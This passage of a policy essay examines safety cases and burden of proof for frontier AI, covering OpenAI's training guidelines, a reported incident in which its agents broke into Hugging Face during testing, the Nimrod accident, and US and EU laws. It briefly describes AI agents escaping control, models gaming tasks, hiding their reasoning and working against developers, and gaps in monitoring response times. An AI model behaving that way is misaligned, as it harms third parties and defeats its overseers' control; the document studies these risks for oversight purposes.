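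The decision to block GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, but it doesn't show what OpenAI does when the evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI's tests had found specific faults. Even a permissive rule would have blocked the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. The August pauses are better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes wait without proof of danger.

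### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". The new guidelines apply earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, whether or not the model has reached a danger threshold.

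The documentation has to cover the sandbox, the monitoring and how the run shapes the model's behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some details. Researchers should check the training tasks for flaws that let a model score well by cheating, and should track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions. Records of agents' actions should be kept where nobody can alter them.

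The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the approval process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, someone else writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk. The team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

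Separate vetoes are a strict form of review. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if each would also wrongly veto 10 per cent of sound runs, together they would block about 27 per cent of sound runs. Three people who read the same document and want the same model finished may not judge independently. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the chance that all three miss one stays near 30 per cent, and the extra vetoes add little protection.

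The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI had already introduced a related rule in August, which said staff should stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation was false. OpenAI's target for raising an alert was also 30 minutes, so a model might continue for an hour before anyone stopped it. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face, but a faster attack could be over by then.

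The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. OpenAI also wants the monitor to have high recall, which means catching nearly all misbehaviour even if that produces more false alarms. Too many false alarms could lead staff to dismiss alerts quickly, and the automatic pause doesn't help if someone acknowledges an alert and wrongly dismisses it.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In September it was still putting the guidelines into practice, and they covered only reinforcement learning. By November it also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

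The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI still has the burden of proof the wrong way round. He argues that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Outsiders expect a guarantee, before training begins, that it won't interfere with their systems, and if that guarantee is hard to give, that is OpenAI's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. The company would then bear the losses from its own decisions. No company could compensate people for a catastrophe, though, so the argument supports running ordinary experiments but not ones that might get completely out of control.

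thezvi considers the guidelines a great improvement, but not enough to make a case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also classify an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right, because attempts are the most direct evidence about the first step in the table. A company that investigated only successful escapes would learn much less about how often its models try.

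### Thresholds for every developer

On 30 November OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

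According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

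(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and lets people compare models on a continuous scale, but it doesn't measure danger directly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could also make its model predict text badly without making it less able to act. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to catch such cases.

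Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Nothing in it sets a permanent ceiling, but a requirement to demonstrate safeguards does limit developers if nobody can meet it and they have to stop in the meantime. How strict it is depends on who sets the thresholds and who decides that the safeguards are sufficient. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman himself calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

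Altman and Brockman cite the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had used the same concern to justify dropping its pledge. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage only if a company's rivals also followed it. A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 could be responsible for the standards.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod

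A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it gives people confidence they shouldn't have. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the defence ministry. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

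This is a severe example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Safety cases encourage it because their writers have to defend a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm a decision already made. Better rules didn't fully solve the problem in British military aviation. Ten years after the inquiry, the Military Aviation Authority reported that its audits had found safety cases for aircraft "poorly defined and understood", especially when the ministry was acquiring new equipment.

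The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks such cases are bad for people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's development, so his criticism applies to badly done cases. This answers the objection in principle, but BAE Systems, an experienced company working within an established system, still produced a bad case.

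OpenAI's written dissent is a more direct remedy, because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side. Clymer and colleagues had suggested a similar document, a "risk case" to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the defence ministry rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is little evidence of whether a second document helps when it is written to attack the first. The dissent is useful only if its author has enough time, expertise and access to find what the training team overlooked, and can disagree with powerful colleagues without damaging their own career.

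Feakins and colleagues at the University of York complain more broadly that most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Passengers trust an aircraft engine partly because it passed its tests, but also because its designers made careful decisions about risk from the beginning and engineers keep checking it until they retire it. The York researchers want AI developers to do the same, for example by considering the dangers of a new type of model before building it.

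OpenAI's guidelines partly achieve this. They apply while a model is still learning, and in them OpenAI asks researchers to choose tasks and scoring methods that don't encourage bad behaviour. But a safety case that covers only reinforcement learning leaves out earlier decisions, such as what data the model first learns from. The York researchers warn against dividing one system's safety into separate cases, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

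### Who checks the developer?

All the people with a veto work for OpenAI. In July the company moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models. A good argument for this is that safety staff who work alongside the developers can influence a model before it is finished, as the York researchers recommend. But a head of safety who reports to a research executive may hesitate to veto a training run that the executive wants. OpenAI has also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

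David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thinks specific rules aren't enough without a change of culture, and that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It has since written that its new requirements slow releases, which would address part of Robinson's criticism if the company keeps accepting the delays.

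OpenAI's guidelines give the Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members at the foundation that controls the company, access to the safety cases. Fortune (2025) reports that California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business. A board committee is more independent than an executive, but it still relies on information from the company.

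Outsiders have begun to see some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these organisations can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it.

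The fourth claim affects how credible the others are. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that it had made none. Apollo's assessment could therefore reveal a weakness in the safety case that the company's own reviewers had missed.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

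thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, which this arrangement doesn't provide. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the documents still give outsiders something definite to test. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* makes the basic demand that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. An assessor who finds an error in a written case can identify which claim it undermines, and under OpenAI's guidelines a serious enough error should stop the run.

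## Who must prove what in frontier AI law

A law binds every developer it covers until legislators change it, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its training guidelines at any time. In 2024, California lawmakers considered requiring developers to determine, before training a new model, whether it could have dangerous capabilities. The law they passed a year later mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. At the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required anyone to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it.

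### California's retreat from proof of safety

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and others expected to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for changes others might make to the model after training.

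A new model could qualify, among other ways, if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive determination. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A determination was unreasonable if it overlooked a risk or a weakness in testing that another developer or an official testing body had already identified. The bill itself contained no test, but this rule would have raised the standard as researchers learned more.

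Under the bill, a developer that couldn't make a "positive safety determination" could still train and release the model if it took extra precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, being able to shut it down, and writing a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. It had to stop only if an unreasonable risk remained, and the developer itself would make the initial judgment about that. To obtain an injunction or have a model deleted, the state's attorney general needed evidence of harm or of an imminent threat. When the evidence was inconclusive, the default was to release the model with safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI later decided to do with their own models.

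Amendments then weakened the duty. The April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to attempt it. For models without a determination, the main standard remained reasonable assurance until August, when legislators replaced it with a duty to take "reasonable care". Reasonable assurance concerns the result, so the developer needs grounds for believing that its precautions will work. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard for conduct in negligence cases, where whoever sues has to prove that the defendant behaved carelessly.

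Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even this version on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. These objections concern how the bill chose the models it covered more than whether developers should be responsible for showing that their models are safe.

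Newsom then asked experts for advice. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties.

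SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its safety plan, but not to show that the plan is good enough. A developer that weakens its plan must publish the new version and explain the change. A company could therefore abandon a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, and still comply.

Checking whether a company follows its plan is also hard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law includes no systematic way to do so, which leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it. They argue that if governments act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules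 later.

That is a reasonable purpose for a first law, but achieving it depends on details that Singer and colleagues were still discussing more than a year after Newsom signed the law. Officials have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and which incident reports need attention first. The report also recommends strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and making sure the state learns enough about serious incidents. If companies publish vague plans and report little, legislators will have no better evidence than before.

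### Auditors, and Europe's presumption of risk

Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits every year from 2028. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies this requirement as the main difference from similar laws in California and New York. With regular audits, outsiders will no longer have to wait for a whistleblower to report problems.

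California has taken a voluntary approach to independent AI assessment. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes the verification organizations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to hire one. Developers with good results have the most reason to volunteer, so the models that cause the most concern may be the ones the public learns least about.

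The European Union's AI Act places one burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission is not convinced, the presumption stands, and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

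The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. A voluntary code of practice comes closer to affirmative safety, because the companies that sign it promise to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But it can order a developer to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a much shorter reprieve than America gave existing chemicals.

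The table compares these laws with SB 1047 and with two bills that were before Congress in late 2026.

| Law or bill | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | When | If nothing is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first text (never law) | The developer: the model has no hazardous capability | A new state office | The developer can reasonably exclude the possibility | Before training, and again after it | Training and release with extra safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains |
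| California SB 53 | A large developer: what its safety plan is, and that it follows it | The public and the state | The developer's own plan | By the time of release, and afterwards | Release is allowed, but the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer: its practices, through an audit | An independent auditor | The auditor's judgement | Every year from 2028 | Release doesn't wait for the audit |
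| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A developer that volunteers: its system meets safety standards | A verification organisation | Working groups will help to identify standards | Whenever the developer chooses | Nothing changes |
| EU AI Act | The developer: it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The European Commission | Evaluation by state-of-the-art methods | Before and after release | Release needs no approval, but the Commission can fine the developer or withdraw the model |
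| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The largest developers: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed assessor and the Commerce Department | The assessor's professional judgement | At least every six months | Use continues unless the government finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act (federal bill) | The developer: it has acted on the government's recommendations | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's review | Before release | No release until the review ends or the government misses its deadline |

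### Federal reviews and bills

Federal testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies joined voluntarily and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A developer that skips the review or breaks the accord can still release its model.

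The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as drug companies could under the 1938 law when the FDA took too long. An understaffed NSA might therefore let through the models that were hardest to assess.

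The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, includes a benefit rule that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose the assessor expects benefits of $100 billion and sees a 5 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model would pass, although the chance of disaster is 5,000 times the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for biological weapons. A benefit rule can allow more risk than a safety rule if the model is valuable enough, and it doesn't require the people who benefit to bear the risk.

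The bill places the burden of proof on different parties. If a model that an assessor has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the assessor would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. But someone injured in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Developers would face fines for failing to hire an assessor or respond to its report. Later regulations would determine when they had to make the recommended changes. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk and explain the finding in writing.

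The AI Kill Switch Act would also rely on the government to act, by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

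By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would start with a prohibition. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats won both chambers in November, though Trump can still veto what they pass. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original bill would have stopped states from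 adding their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements, but her new outline would leave stricter state laws in force. Technology companies want a single national standard. A trade group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (reported in Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*), mostly through extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumed.

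### Demands for approval before release

*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, argues that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who would have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague to be a legal requirement. As a minimum, he proposes requiring proof that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Regulators would immediately remove any system that did any of these things, including every copy of an openly available model.

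This is a much smaller demand than proof that a system is beneficial, and Russell says meeting it wouldn't make a system harmless. He also hopes the requirement would push developers to research how to make AI predictable. But some of his examples are much easier to specify than others. A developer might prove that a verified kernel confines a model to one computer, whatever the model tries to do. Proving that a chatbot will never defame anyone would require a definition of defamation that a verifier could apply, and whether a statement is defamatory depends partly on whether it is true.

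In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, organised a public statement that went further. Its signatories, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The first condition sets a high standard of proof but doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree. The second is separate from safety, so the public could refuse even if every expert were satisfied.

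Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more gradual approach in July 2026. Developers would voluntarily give a US-led standards body access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The review might later become compulsory, but until then a developer that expected to fail could decline it. Business Standard reports that the body would test for dangers in cybersecurity and biology and for attempts to get around safeguards, and would update its tests every quarter. The plan would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt less advanced ones from start-ups and universities.

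### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" as an alternative to a single government reviewer. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The government could ask for improvement as well as safety. If it required self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, for example, a company would have to show that its cars made the roads safer.

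This approach works best where officials can count the outcome, as they can with road accidents. A catastrophe that has never happened has no rate to compare, so the private regulator would have to fall back on the tests and arguments that developers already use.

Another difficulty is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this would reward leniency, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but that may come too late, since a regulator could earn fees for years before a rare disaster exposed its mistakes. Insurance has the same weakness when the damage would exceed everything the insurer owns.

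The private regulators would also need reliable ways to check what companies told them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the first, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the second level is a realistic near-term goal for leading developers, but that the top two aren't yet feasible. No auditor could currently meet a legal requirement for the fourth level.

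### The case against prior approval

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against such restrictions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. If they are right about this, assessors could not do the calculation that the FRONTIER Act requires.

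Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning policies that help society withstand many kinds of trouble, including unforeseen ones. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers could make society more fragile. Everyone would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could have widespread effects. The restrictions would also become harder to enforce as training became cheaper, and people who had relied on them would have built few other defences. In addition, a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, so it makes more sense to improve email filters and train staff than to attempt to build a model that nobody can misuse.

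The main reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes with adoption. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any customer could use the model, so a rule that applied only at release would also have come too late. The incident also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, which shows the value of defences outside the developer's control. The two approaches are compatible, since a government can fund better email filters and vaccines and still require evidence before a company trains an especially dangerous model. Resilience is least convincing as a substitute for prior approval when the first failure could be too large to recover from.

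Prior approval may also protect the large companies it is supposed to restrain, because they can afford auditors and lawyers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that SB 1047 would harm smaller developers already "at a disadvantage to today's tech giants", as quoted by Fortune (2024). The bill's first version was especially hard on developers who wanted to publish a model for others to modify. Without a positive determination, they needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from turning the model into one that caused critical harm, which is extremely difficult once anyone can download and retrain it.

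Legislators have responded by exempting smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. This addresses most of Li's objection, but Newsom's applies again because a small company can build a dangerous specialised model. Bengio, who called SB 1047 "a positive and reasonable step", signed the later call for a ban on superintelligence, which would apply to companies of any size.

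The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed test. Without one, an official can refuse or approve any model, and developers can't predict the decision. Russell's answer is to begin with a few specific prohibitions. Another answer, the one in SB 53, is to make companies disclose what they do until regulators know enough to set a standard.

A law can also impose a duty before there is a detailed test for meeting it. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" drug studies in 1962, but the FDA didn't define them in detail until 1970. But by 1962 medical researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade and broadly agreed on what made a good one. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, so a similar duty would leave regulators to develop the method while developers waited for a decision.
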